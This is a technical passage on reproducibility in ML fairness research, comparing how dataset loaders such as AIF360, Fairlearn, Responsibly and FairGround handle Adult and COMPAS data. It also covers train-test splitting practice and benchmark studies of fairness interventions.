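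Stratifying matters more for very small groups. If only ten members of a group in the dataset have a positive label, a random split will leave all ten out of the test set about 3% of the time, and the group's true-positive rate will then be undefined. Stratifying by outcome alone does not prevent this. A split stratified by both group and outcome also depends on how the researcher defines the groups, so moving an age boundary can change the split even if the seed stays the same.

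Balancing a test set changes the proportions instead of preserving them. In the income example with 500 men and 200 women, the demographic parity difference was 0.18. If the test set had equal numbers of high and low earners within each sex, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a difference of 0.05.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared balanced and random test sets from the Adult dataset, using eight fairness methods based on language models. The average demographic parity gap was 138% larger on the random test sets, and two metrics based on error rates were 50% and 36% larger. A method tested on balanced data can therefore look much fairer than it would on the original population.

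### One fixed split or several

If every paper uses the same fixed split, readers can compare methods on the same people, and a second team can try to match a published number exactly. But a result from one split doesn't show how much it would change with another. In the earlier example, the uncertainty stays at ±0.14 however many papers use those 210 truly positive people, because the same chance error affects every paper.

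A single split also makes researchers more likely to tune their methods to one test set, even unintentionally. Suppose a team tries 20 variants with the same true gap, and any two disagree as often as the classifiers in the paired example. By chance alone, the best variant's gap will be about 0.07 smaller than the average of the 20, and this advantage will tend to disappear on new people. The team can avoid the problem by choosing a variant on separate validation data, but the field as a whole can still favour methods that happen to do well on a popular test set.

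Benchmark organisers can reduce this risk by keeping the test set private. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, does this with part of its data and publishes checksums so outsiders can verify that nobody has replaced it. This isn't possible for Adult or COMPAS, because all their rows are already public.

Publishing several fixed splits, such as ten lists of test rows, keeps comparisons between methods fair and shows how much the results vary across splits. Researchers run every method on all ten, compare the methods within each split, and report the average difference and its range. They can still tune to the test data, but a method can no longer succeed just because it suits one particular test set.

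The ten test sets can also cover the whole dataset without overlapping, as in cross-validation. In the earlier example, the combined results would then include 133 people from the smaller group and 567 from the larger one whose true label is positive, which would reduce the standard error from 0.070 to about 0.039.

The results of ten-fold cross-validation are not independent, because any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their rows. Researchers who treat them as independent will underestimate the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues also warn that cross-validation can be unreliable when models vary a lot, which is a reason to train more than one model on each split.

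The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Ten splits with five training seeds each require 50 runs per method, which is manageable for logistic regression on Adult but may be impractical for a large neural network. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of training settings also markedly affects results, and that varying everything would take a prohibitive amount of computation. A team with limited computing resources can use a few trial runs to find out which source of randomness affects the results most. For logistic regression, that will usually be the split, so ten splits with one seed are more informative than one split with ten seeds.

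## What shared data-loading packages do

Loading packages let a second team run the data steps as code. Some packages only download a table, while others return rows that are already encoded, grouped and split.

### Loaders in fairness toolkits

Several loaders are part of larger toolkits that mainly provide interventions and metrics. Simson and colleagues count eight datasets in AIF360, six in Fairlearn and 11 in Aequitas Flow.

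In AIF360, a dataset object stores the table and the choices that the toolkit's metrics depend on: the target column, the favourable outcome, the protected attributes and the privileged groups. The toolkit reads its data from a folder inside its installation, and users may have to put the files there themselves. For a US survey of medical spending, they must first accept a licence, download the data and convert the file.

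Fairlearn downloads a dataset and by default keeps a copy in a folder called `.fairlearn-data`. The copy protects an experiment from later changes to the source file, but two people who downloaded the data at different times may have different copies without knowing it. Fairlearn's options mostly control the format of the returned data, so the researcher still has to handle missing values, encode categories and split the rows.

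Folktables, the Python package that Ding and colleagues released with ACSIncome, separates downloading the data from defining the task. The download code fetches the census survey for the year and states that the researcher specifies. The task definition lists the features, the target, the rule for converting the target to yes or no, the group column and the filters for selecting whose records to keep. ACSIncome is one of five ready-made definitions. A researcher who wants a different income threshold can write a new definition without changing the download code.

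Other packages also offer ACSIncome, with different defaults. If the user names no state, Fairlearn returns data for all 50 states and Puerto Rico. badr's *Datasets* documents a Python package that returns data already split, and its equivalent function fetches only Wyoming, the least populous state, by default. "ACSIncome with default settings" can therefore refer to either set of data.

Hirzel and Feffer's suite, published in 2023, covers 20 datasets, most of them from OpenML. Its functions are part of Lale, IBM's open-source library (*Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets*). Each function returns the features, the target and a short machine-readable record of the favourable outcome and the reference groups. For Adult, the record gives an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome, and "White" and "Male" as the reference groups. Users don't have to enter these choices themselves,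 and readers can look them up.

By default, most of the functions change the features very little, so users have to do much of the preprocessing themselves. The COMPAS function returns 51 feature columns, including `is_recid`, which records whether the person reoffended at all. A classifier trained on every column could predict the label largely from `is_recid`.

Many of the functions have an option called `preprocess`, which the documentation describes mainly as a way to encode columns. For the file on violent reoffending, it also removes every defendant who is not African-American or Caucasian, keeps only five features, and reduces the number of prior offences to three bands. The suite also sets age boundaries, which are not always the same across datasets. People aged exactly 25 belong to the older group in Bank Marketing but the younger group in German Credit.

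### How many rows each package returns

Two more toolkits show how much loaders can differ on the same dataset. The *Datasets* page for Responsibly, a Python toolkit, gives the size of the COMPAS data it loads. Fairness.jl's *Fairness Datasets* describes the loaders in that Julia toolkit. The table gives default row counts, with FairGround's counted before its optional transformations.

| Package | Adult | COMPAS, two-year reoffending |
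|---|---|---|
| IBM | 48,842 | 6,172 |
| Responsibly | 45,222 | 6,172 |
| Fairness.jl | 32,561 | 6,907 |
| Simson and colleagues (FairGround) | 32,560 | 6,172 |

For Adult, IBM's function combines the training and test files and keeps people with missing values. Responsibly also combines the files but drops the 3,620 people with missing values, leaving 45,222. Holistic AI's *Introduction to the Dataset Object*, a guide to another Python toolkit, includes an example table whose groups also add up to 45,222 people, so it probably uses the same rows as Responsibly.

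Fairness.jl uses only the training file. It seems to treat a missing value as one more category, because its table has nine types of employer, 15 occupations and 42 countries, in each case one more than Adult's documentation lists. This keeps everyone in the data, but it makes people with an unknown occupation a group that the model can learn from.

FairGround's table also comes from the training file but is one row short, perhaps because software read the first person's record as a header. FairGround's version of Communities and Crime has 1,993 rows, while IBM and Fairness.jl report 1,994.

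For COMPAS, three packages agree because they return the sample that ProPublica used for its regressions. IBM's code applies ProPublica's filters even if the user has not asked for any preprocessing. It requires a screening within 30 days of the arrest, a matching criminal case and a valid score, and it leaves out minor traffic offences. Responsibly's counts by race show who remains:

| Race | Defendants |
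|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 |
| Caucasian | 2,103 |
| Hispanic | 509 |
| Other | 343 |
| Asian | 31 |
| Native American | 11 |

A 30% test set would contain only about nine Asian defendants and three Native American defendants.

Tables with the same 6,172 rows can have different numbers of columns. IBM reports 51, FairGround 53 and Responsibly 56. IBM has two fewer than FairGround because its function returns the target separately and uses the identifier column to label the rows.

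Fairness.jl's copy of the COMPAS data has 6,907 rows, which matches neither ProPublica's full two-year file (7,214 rows) nor its regression sample. The documentation describes the copy as a reduced version with eight features but doesn't explain how it was reduced. Another team would therefore have to use the package to get the same sample of defendants.

The packages also differ in their violent reoffending data. IBM's function applies the filters and returns 4,020 rows, while FairGround's table has 4,743, the same number as the unfiltered file. FairGround's other COMPAS table is filtered, so a researcher who compares the two is comparing different kinds of samples.

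Other datasets also differ between packages. For Bank Marketing, IBM's function fetches the older file, with 45,211 rows, while Fairness.jl has the newer one, with 41,188. IBM's version of a law school dataset has 20,800 rows, while FairGround has one version with 22,407 and another with 18,692.

### A loader that stops if the count is wrong

Responsibly's loader for Adult checks its own work. It follows these steps:

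1. Read the training and test files, treating a question mark as a missing value, and mark which file each row came from.
2. Drop every row with a missing value.
3. Drop `fnlwgt`, a column of survey weights.
4. Remove the full stop that follows each income label in the test file.
5. Stop with an error unless the table has 45,222 rows and 15 columns, with 30,162 rows from the training file and 15,060 from the test file.

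The last step takes only a few lines of code. The check on the total looks essentially like this:

```python
assert len(df) == 45222, "wrong number of rows"
```

If the source file changed, or a new version of the software no longer treated question marks as missing values, the count would be wrong and the program would stop. It would also stop if the software read the first person's row in the training file as a header. Without the check, the experiment would run on the wrong set of people and still produce a plausible number.

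The check can't catch every mistake. If someone deleted step 4, the table would still have 45,222 rows, but the target would have four values instead of two, because the program would treat ">50K" and ">50K." as different outcomes. A check on the target's values would catch that. Column counts can mislead too. Responsibly's table has 15 columns, the same number as the original Adult file, but the loader has removed the survey weights and added a column for the source file.

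Responsibly loads, preprocesses and validates the data when the user creates the dataset object, so the user can't forget to run the checks. The package includes its own copy of the Adult files, so a change on an external server won't affect it.

### What FairGround's annotations record

A loader has to specify the target column, the feature columns and which outcome is desirable. In most packages, those decisions are scattered through the code. Simson and colleagues recorded them for FairGround in a common format, with 35 annotated fields per dataset.

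Some of the fields hold what the package needs to get the data, such as the web address, the file's name inside an archive, and column names for files without a header. Others describe a typical experiment: the usual features, the target, the available protected attributes, and the desirable and undesirable outcomes. The rest give background, such as the licence, the country, the years the data describe, and other names for the dataset.

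Two authors made the annotations with help from research assistants, and a third reviewed a random subset. The "usual" features are best treated as an informed choice, because so many papers poorly document the features they use.

The package also computes 27 properties from each table, such as the share of missing values and the difference between groups in how often the desirable outcome occurs. For another property, it trains a random forest to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. A high score means that a classifier could still infer the protected attribute after its column was removed.

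Each dataset variant has its own identifier, and variants of the same dataset share a base name. A paper that names `bank_full` or `bank_additional_full` therefore specifies which Bank Marketing file it used. Counting variants separately also makes the corpus look more varied than it is. Its 44 entries come from about 22 sources, and ten of the entries are large and small versions of five folktables tasks.

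A scenario combines a dataset with a choice of protected attributes. The 44 datasets give 136 scenarios because many have several attributes that a researcher could protect, alone or in combination. Scenario identifiers in the *Collections* of FairML Datasets, FairGround's Python package, contain the dataset and the attributes, as in `adult:race`, `compas_2_years:age` and `bank:age;marital`.

Simson and colleagues wanted to respect the datasets' licences, so the package downloads each raw data file from its original source instead of including it, and can keep a local copy. Twelve of the 44 datasets have no permissive licence on record, including all three COMPAS variants, for which Simson and colleagues found no licence. For the other 32, they also released prepared and binarised tables, which researchers can use without depending on the original websites.

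Package developers also decide how to handle datasets with known problems. IBM's code includes the Boston Housing dataset, which has a column derived from the share of Black residents, but hides its loading function from ordinary users. *Datasets*, part of Fairlearn's user guide, has a chapter on the same dataset's problems. FairGround keeps problematic datasets so that researchers can compare results with earlier work. According to its documentation, *FairML Datasets*, the package displays warnings for datasets with known issues, and its developers recommend against using them without a specific reason.

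### From download to a finished table

FairGround's pipeline has five stages, and the researcher can take the data out after any of them.

**Download.** The package fetches the file from the address in the annotations and unpacks it if necessary.

To prepare a dataset, the package turns the file into a table, adds column names if the file has none, and runs any code the dataset needs. This code removes people from some datasets. The prepared COMPAS table has 6,172 rows, and no later option can restore the other 1,042 people in ProPublica's two-year file. The prepared data for one panel of the medical spending survey have 15,830 rows, while IBM's function returns 16,578 without preprocessing.

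**Transform.** The package selects columns, handles missing values and encodes the target and features. FairML Datasets' *Transformations* contains the source code for this stage, with these options:

| Decision | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Usual features, protected attributes and target | Keep all columns |
| Missing numbers | Fill in the column's median | Drop the rows or the columns |
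| Missing categories | Make "missing" a category | Drop the rows or the columns |
| Target | 1 for the desirable outcome, 0 for anything else | 1 for the most common outcome |
| Several protected attributes | Keep them separate | Combine them into one yes/no column |
| Values of protected attributes | Leave unchanged | Largest group against everyone else |
| Categorical features | One yes/no column per category | Leave unchanged |
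| Categories per feature | Keep the 200 most common and merge the rest | Another limit, or none |

The **binarise** stage uses the same code but reduces each protected attribute to two values, the largest group and everyone else. If there are several attributes, it then combines them.

**Split.** The package divides the rows into training and test sets, with a validation set if the researcher wants one.

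Several of these defaults affect what a fairness metric measures. The target setting, for example, determines which outcome counts as positive. FairGround's annotations define the desirable outcome as the one good for the people affected, so a positive prediction in COMPAS would mean that someone will not reoffend. Most papers use the opposite convention, so their results for metrics based only on true-positive rates are not comparable with FairGround's.

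If a dataset has no annotated desirable outcome, the package treats the most common outcome as positive. A comment in the code flags this as a major assumption.

Missing values can also affect group membership. The package replaces them with the median in every numeric column it keeps, including protected attributes such as age, so a person whose age is missing falls into the group that contains the median age. The package also returns a separate column showing which rows had missing values, which researchers can give to the model or use to check whether one group is missing more data.

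Because the package calculates the median before splitting the data, test rows can influence the training data. Suppose the known values in a column are 20, 30 and 40 in the training set and 90 and 100 in the test set. The median is 40 for all five values and 30 for the training rows alone, so a missing value in the training set is filled with 40 instead of 30. The effect is usually small in a large table. Researchers who want to avoid it can take the prepared table, split it, and calculate the median from the training rows. badr similarly standardises numeric features using only the training set.

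The yes/no encoding applies to columns stored as text or categories. Adult has six such features besides sex and race, which would become 95 columns based on the category counts in Fairness.jl's table. The 200-category limit doesn't affect Adult, because the feature with the most categories has only 42. In a dataset with 250 job titles, the package would keep the 200 most common and merge the other 50 into "OTHER". The package treats category codes stored as plain numbers as quantities, so researchers should check the column types.

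Protected attributes stay in the table because the researcher needs them to compute the metric. They do not go through the yes/no encoding, so a text column such as sex would cause an error in many classifiers unless the researcher encodes or removes it. Age stays a number, so the researcher has to choose the boundaries between age groups.

The binarised stage makes more of these decisions. If the researcher protects both sex and race in Adult, it gives a 1 to people who belong to the largest group on both, which means White men. Everyone else, including White women and Black men, gets a 0. By default, badr also returns two groups when it combines sex and race, but it merges the combinations until two remain. The groups in the two tables may therefore differ, even though both are based on "sex and race".

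### Whether the split is fixed

Simson and colleagues describe "standardized data splits" as part of FairGround. But the examples in their paper and in FairML Datasets' *Getting Started* call the splitting functions without a seed and contain no mention of stored lists of test rows, so they don't show whether two teams would get the same split. Researchers can check by running the function in two separate sessions and comparing the rows. Even if the rows match, a later release could change the default, so setting a seed and saving the test rows is safer.

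Other packages handle the split in different ways:

| Package | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| badr | Random split with 30% for testing and seed 42 |
| AIF360 (version 0.2.3) | Split in file order, without shuffling |
| Responsibly (Adult) | No new split, but a column marks the original training and test files |
| IBM | All rows together, with no split |

AIF360's default train/test split is repeatable as long as the row order stays the same, but it isn't random. If the file is sorted by date or outcome, the test set will differ systematically from the training set. With badr, two people using the same version and data should get the same rows.

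When a loader does not split the data, researchers often use *train_test_split* from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. This function shuffles the rows but has no default seed, so the split normally changes each time the program runs.

### A short example

This program loads Adult with sex as the protected attribute, applies FairGround's default transformations and makes a split that others can repeat:

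```python
from fairml_datasets import Scenario
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

# 1. Choose the dataset and the protected attribute
scenario = Scenario(dataset="adult", sensitive_columns=["sex"])

# 2. Download and prepare the data, then check the size
df = scenario.load(stage="prepared")
assert len(df) == 32560

# 3. Apply the default transformations
table, info = scenario.transform(df)

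# 4. Split with an explicit seed
train, test = train_test_split(table, test_size=0.3, random_state=1)

# 5. Separate the features from the target and protected attribute
target = scenario.get_target_column()
not_features = [target] + info.sensitive_columns
X_train = train.drop(columns=not_features)
y_train = train[target]

# 6. Save the row numbers of the test set
test.index.to_series().to_csv("test_rows.csv", index=False)
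```

In step 1, the program creates a scenario. According to FairML Datasets' *Scenario*, a scenario works like any other dataset in the package, except that it passes the chosen attributes on to the transformation. To use race as the protected attribute instead, a researcher would change one word.

Step 2, which borrows an idea from Responsibly, checks the number of rows against FairGround's published count, which is 32,560 for Adult. If a later release restores the missing row, the program will stop and the researcher will know that the data have changed.

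Step 3 returns the transformed table and a record of what happened to the protected attributes. The record is necessary because a transformation can replace several protected columns with one new column. In step 5, the program uses the record to keep sex out of the features. A researcher who wants the classifier to use sex would have to encode it first.

Step 4 splits the transformed table, as the package's documentation does, and uses scikit-learn's function because its seed is explicit. The longer example in the FairGround paper transforms the data but then splits the original table, so anyone who copies it will train on untransformed data.

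The row numbers saved in step 6 refer to the prepared table and start at 0. If FairGround's version of Adult is missing the first person, every row number will be one lower than in the original file, also counted from 0. A team using the original file would then need to add 1 to each.

### What a paper still has to report

A loading package shortens the description of an experiment but doesn't replace it. For the example above, a paper could report the following:

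| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Package and version | `fairml-datasets` 0.2.5 |
| Dataset identifier | `adult` |
| Scenario | `adult:sex` |
| Stage | Transformed |
| Changed options | None |
| Data received | Download date, 32,560 rows and the raw file's SHA-256 checksum |
| Use of the protected attribute | Excluded from the features |
| Split | 30% for testing, seed 1, with the scikit-learn version and a list of test rows |

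The package version matters because default settings are part of the code and can change between versions. If a paper gives the version and lists only the options that differ from the defaults, a reader can look up the rest. Names in the code can change too. Code in the FairGround paper imports a collection called `DeCorrelatedSmall`, which is spelled `DecorrelatedSmall` in the documentation, and Python treats these as different names.

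The changed options matter because FairGround's transformation stage allows up to 288 combinations of options for one dataset and one choice of protected attributes, even without changing the limit on categories. Some combinations produce identical tables, for example when no values are missing, but a reader can't assume that two papers used the same combination.

The scenario identifies the protected attribute but not always the groups. For `compas_2_years:age`, a paper also has to give the age boundaries. For race, it should state whether the experiment kept all the groups or used the binarised version.

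In June 2026, PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, listed release 0.2.5 of FairGround's *FairML Datasets* package. The package's page gives SHA-256 checksums for its files and links the release to a specific saved state of the source code. Those checksums don't cover the datasets, so a paper that uses the package needs its own checksum for the data.

Researchers should take that checksum from the downloaded file, not the transformed table. FairGround's code can put the columns in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the transformed table's checksum. To compare transformed tables, two teams can first sort the columns by name and save the tables in the same format.

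The package can also export prepared tables from the command line, which is useful for teams that work in R or want to archive the data behind a paper. They can also publish the exported table if the licence allows it. For COMPAS, where the licence is unclear, they can instead publish the loading script and checksum, so that another team can download the file and confirm that it matches.

It is hard to tell how many researchers report their data this way or use FairGround. The project's PyPI page and documentation do not give usage figures or list papers by outside teams that use the package.

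## Comparisons in which every method gets the same data

When everyone can load the same table, researchers can hold the data, preparation and train-test split constant and change only the method. In *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) collected results from earlier papers and found that reported accuracy differed by up to 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit, which they attribute to inconsistent data preparation and splits. The papers also tested different methods, which probably explains part of the difference, but the published numbers do not show how much.

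Several teams have since run many methods on identical inputs. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) tested how well interventions generalize to new data. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) examined whether newer methods had improved on a simple older one. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) introduced a benchmark that researchers can adapt to their own problem. The FairGround experiment by Simson and colleagues uses the most datasets.

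| Study | Datasets | Methods | Size | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | 9 | 3 interventions | 27 combinations, 100 splits each | Splits; random forest with default settings |
| Han and colleagues | 10 tabular, 4 image | 7 in-processing methods and a baseline | 45,079 runs | Preparation and splitting procedure |
| Cruz and Hardt | 6 | 5 interventions paired with 4 standard models | 11,000 models | Split, number of settings tried, permitted gap |
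| Defrance and colleagues | 6 | 10 interventions | 7 fairness definitions, 3 ways to define groups | Preparation and training pipeline |
| Simson and colleagues | 44 | 7 interventions and a baseline | 5,440 models | Preparation, splits and metrics |

Within each study, every method gets the same inputs, but the inputs differ between studies. For example, ACSIncome has 195,665 people in the benchmark by Han and colleagues and 1,664,500 in the one by Defrance and colleagues.

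The studies also measure fairness on different scales. In the earlier income example, the classifier predicted high income for 30% of men and 12% of women, a demographic parity difference of 0.18. Agrawal and colleagues divide the smaller rate by the larger, which gives 0.40, and on their scale 1 is perfect. Defrance and colleagues compare each group's rate $\gamma_q$ with the rate for everyone, $\bar{\gamma}$, and take the largest relative difference:

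$$\max_q \left| \frac{\gamma_q}{\bar{\gamma}} - 1 \right|$$

The overall rate is 174/700, or about 0.249, so the result is 0.52. Readers can compare methods within one of these benchmarks, but not scores from different benchmarks.

### Whether interventions help at all

Agrawal and colleagues tested reweighing and two post-processing methods, one that randomly flips some predictions to equalise error rates and a more general one of their own. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times to get 100 train-test splits for each dataset.

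Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely, although it was expected to stay level or fall only a little. Fairness was expected to improve but could also worsen, and a gain on one split could disappear on another. On Adult and three other datasets, none of the three interventions achieved full fairness.

The team also tried interventions at partial strength. If full reweighing gives a row a weight of 1.6, for example, half-strength reweighing gives it 1.3, midway between 1.6 and the normal weight of 1. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and intervention, partial strength produced the fairer classifier on new data. They suggest that a fairness constraint makes the trained classifier more variable, especially when one group is small, so enforcing it fully can do more harm than good.

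The design explains part of the disappointing result. Reweighing targets demographic parity, which none of the nine experiments measured. They also used four different fairness metrics, so when an intervention did better on one dataset than on another with a different metric, readers cannot tell whether the data or the metric made the difference. Later benchmarks avoid this by using the same metrics on every dataset.

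Some datasets also leave an intervention almost nothing to remove. Han and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers with ten combinations of split and seed and measured the gap between men and women:

| Dataset | Demographic parity difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.167 | 0.007 |
| German Credit | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| ACSMobility | 0.002 | 0.002 |

ACSMobility, a census task about who moved home, had almost no gap. German Credit had one, but it varied so much that a method could appear to succeed or fail by luck. Its labels for sex are also unreliable. Han and colleagues recommend Adult and advise against the other two for testing fairness methods.

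More recent evidence also suggests the starting gap matters. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested one post-processing method in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, farm lending and education. The method reduced unfairness in 9 of the 14 cases where the demographic parity difference started above 0.2. It increased unfairness in 3 of the 4 cases where the difference started below 0.05. One evaluation duplicates another, and counting the two as one changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

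Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and chance could produce some of this pattern. If a gap is small partly by luck, almost any change to the predictions is likely to make it larger. Still, a researcher who starts with a gap of 0.03 has little to gain from an intervention and should check that it does no harm.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

Two methods can receive the same data and still not get a fair comparison. Cruz and Hardt found two common errors in papers that claimed to beat post-processing with a separate cut-off for each group. These invented results contain both:

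| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| New method, using a neural network | 80% | 0.05 |
| Post-processing, using logistic regression | 77% | 0 |

The new method could leave a gap of 0.05, while post-processing had to remove the gap completely, so the looser limit may explain some of the new method's apparent three-point gain in accuracy. The neural network may also produce better scores than logistic regression, with or without a fairness method.

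Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to separate these effects. They take the scores from a model trained with a fairness method and choose the group cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose this raises the neural network to 82%, while logistic regression without any constraint reaches 79%. The network is then three points more accurate when fairness is ignored for both models. A fair test would apply post-processing to the network's own scores and allow the same gap of 0.05.

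For each prediction task, they followed these steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the rows, using 50 randomly chosen settings for each of 20 algorithms. Four of these were standard models, and the other 16 combined a standard model with a pre-processing or in-processing method.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set containing 20% of the rows, and select the most accurate.
3. Choose new cut-offs for that one model at each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
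4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

In all 11 evaluations, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. This is consistent with the theoretical result that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way to equalise error rates.

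The other methods can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model that used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, because an in-processing method can take ten times as long to train as the standard model.

The result may also depend on having a lot of data. The datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows, so the validation sets were large enough to set cut-offs precisely. With the 1,000 rows of German Credit, a cut-off that equalises error rates on the validation data could easily fail to equalise them on the test data, as happened in some of the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt left out German Credit and COMPAS because of their known faults.

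Post-processing also has a practical drawback, because it requires each person's group membership at the moment of decision, which Defrance and colleagues describe as often infeasible. The in-processing methods that Han and colleagues tested need this information only during training. Of these, HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, gave the best overall balance of fairness and performance, particularly on tabular data. Adversarial debiasing was unstable and hard to control.

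"Best" here means best of the methods each study tested. Han and colleagues did not test post-processing, and Cruz and Hardt did not test HSIC. Defrance and colleagues compared post-processing with five in-processing methods, none of which was HSIC.

Defrance and colleagues argue that looking for the best method on each dataset has limited practical value, because methods also differ in the problem they solve. They list four such differences:

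- **When the method acts.** A company that buys a trained model cannot change the training data.
- **How it defines groups.** Some methods accept only two groups. Others accept many, including combinations such as Black women, or treat sex and race as separate questions.
- **Which fairness definition it pursues.** A method built for demographic parity is at a disadvantage if the benchmark measures true-positive rates.
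- **What it returns.** Some methods are designed to make yes-or-no decisions fair, and others to make the underlying scores fair. The scores matter more if a person makes the final decision.

Their benchmark therefore reports results separately for different group definitions, fairness definitions and types of output, so readers can look up the setting that matches their own.

The benchmark also includes a dataset of 856 school students with two sets of labels, one recording people's predictions of how each student would do and the other recording how the student actually did. Methods train on the predictions, which Defrance and colleagues assume are much more biased, and the benchmark scores them against the actual outcomes. With ordinary data, the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, so a method that removes the bias appears less accurate. Researchers can use this dataset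 to check whether fairness really reduces accuracy, although 856 students is a small sample.

Benchmarks from 2026 show how much it matters which methods are compared. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* points out that earlier work on reducing bias with language models compared prompting strategies with each other but not with traditional methods. In its own experiments, which tested both kinds on the same tabular datasets, the traditional methods consistently did better.

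*Where to Intervene?* trains models on synthetic tables, which contain artificial records with noise added to protect people's privacy. Post-processing was the most reliable type of intervention, but the individual methods differed. A method that changes decisions close to the cut-off gave the most consistent improvement, equalized odds post-processing was stable, and a variant, calibrated equalized odds, was the most erratic of the three. Conclusions about post-processing therefore depend on which method is tested.

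### FairGround's 5,440 models

Simson and colleagues used the whole FairGround corpus to find out how far the choice of dataset affects a comparison. They tested seven interventions:

| Stage | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Before training | Learning fair representations; disparate impact remover |
| During training | Adversarial debiasing; meta-algorithm; GerryFair; grid search reduction |
| After training | Group-specific thresholds |

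The baseline was logistic regression with no intervention, and the methods that act before or after training also used logistic regression. Every method received the package's default binarised tables. If a dataset had fewer than four protected attributes, the team tested each attribute and every pair. Otherwise, they tested only single attributes. This gave 136 scenarios across the datasets. The team ran eight methods on each scenario with five seeds, each with its own train-test split, for a total of 5,440 models.

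The team scored each model on two measures of performance and two of fairness, then subtracted the baseline's score on each measure to get a "delta score". If the baseline has a demographic parity difference of 0.12 and a method has one of 0.09, the method's delta score is −0.03. The baseline uses the same scenario and seed as the method, so differences in the data cannot explain the change.

Many of the changes were no larger than 0.01 in either direction, so in those cases the intervention had practically no effect. A sizeable share were larger, and with these, fairness typically improved while performance fell.

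No method ranked first in every scenario. Learning fair representations, grid search reduction and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. It also did poorly in the experiments by Cruz and Hardt, where it achieved high fairness only by losing a lot of accuracy. This is compatible with its good rankings, because a ranking based on fairness alone doesn't reflect lost accuracy. For example, a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has a demographic parity difference of 0, which is a perfect score.

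Results from a small set of datasets can also be misleading. Three of the seven interventions never achieved the best equalized odds difference on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, but across all 44 datasets, every intervention was best at least once. Some of this is expected, since each method has many more chances to come first by luck on 44 datasets than on three.

To find out what explains the differences, Simson and colleagues trained a random forest for each intervention to predict its delta scores from properties of the dataset. For the equalized odds difference, one property, how well the other columns predict the protected attribute, was influential for every method. Differences between groups in how often the good outcome occurs were critical for some methods and negligible for others. These findings help researchers decide which datasets to try, but they do not show that changing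 one of these properties would change the result.

Simson and colleagues call these results illustrative, not a definitive benchmark. It is also not entirely clear which post-processing method they tested. They describe it as group-specific thresholds in the text but as calibrated equalized odds in one of the results tables. The latter is a different method, and it proved the most erratic in *Where to Intervene?*.

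### What identical inputs can and cannot settle

Suppose one paper finds method A fairer than method B on the Adult dataset, and another paper finds the opposite. The papers may have used different files, groups or splits. If a third team runs both methods on one prepared table, it removes those causes of disagreement and can say which method is fairer on that table.

Now suppose that the same team finds A fairer on Adult and B fairer on ACSIncome. Preparing the data identically for both methods cannot remove this difference, and both results can be correct, because which method is fairer depends on the dataset. A paper that reports only results on Adult would miss this, even if anyone could reproduce its numbers exactly.

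The team has to rule out chance before drawing that conclusion, because fairness scores vary between splits. FairGround's experiment used five seeds per scenario, which can reveal large reversals between datasets, but many of the small reversals may be noise. Agrawal and colleagues used 100 splits for this reason.

### Choosing a small but varied set of scenarios

Few researchers have the resources to test a new method on all 136 scenarios, so Simson and colleagues offer smaller collections, built by looking for scenarios where interventions behave differently.

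They first compute the Spearman correlation between the delta scores of every pair of scenarios. If the same methods do well and badly in both, the correlation is close to 1, and testing on the second scenario adds little. The algorithm starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, then repeatedly adds the remaining scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen.

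Take three scenarios from different datasets, with these invented correlations:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adult and bank | 0.8 |
| Adult and heart | 0.1 |
| Bank and heart | −0.3 |

The average correlation is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 for adult, (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.25 for bank and (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.10 for heart, so the algorithm starts with heart. Bank comes next because its correlation with heart is −0.3, compared with 0.1 for adult. Adult's average correlation with the two chosen scenarios is 0.45.

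Whether the algorithm selects adult depends on the stopping rule. The algorithm can stop at a fixed number of scenarios, and a collection of three would include adult. It can also stop when no remaining scenario has an average correlation below a limit. With a limit of 0, the collection would contain only heart and bank.

With a fixed size of five, the algorithm chose these scenarios from the full corpus:

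| Dataset | Protected attributes |
|---|---|
| ACSPublicCoverage (health insurance) | Race |
| Heart disease | Sex |
| US mortgage applications | Sex and race |
| New York police stops | Sex, race and age |
| ACSEmployment (small version) | Race |

With a limit of 0, it chose 22. Other collections contain only permissively licensed datasets, or only one dataset per country. None of the five scenarios in the small collection comes from Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

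When the algorithm adds a scenario, it removes all other scenarios that use the same dataset, but it treats variants of a dataset as separate datasets. The collection of 22 therefore includes three versions of German Credit, all with age as a protected attribute, and three of COMPAS. Researchers who count the 22 scenarios as 22 independent tests would overstate their evidence.

Noise may also influence the selection. If interventions barely change the scores in a scenario, their ranking is mostly random and will correlate weakly with the rankings in other scenarios. The algorithm could then pick that scenario because its ranking is uninformative. The heart disease data have only 303 rows, so a 30% test set would contain about 91 people. Repeating the selection with new seeds would show which scenarios are still selected.

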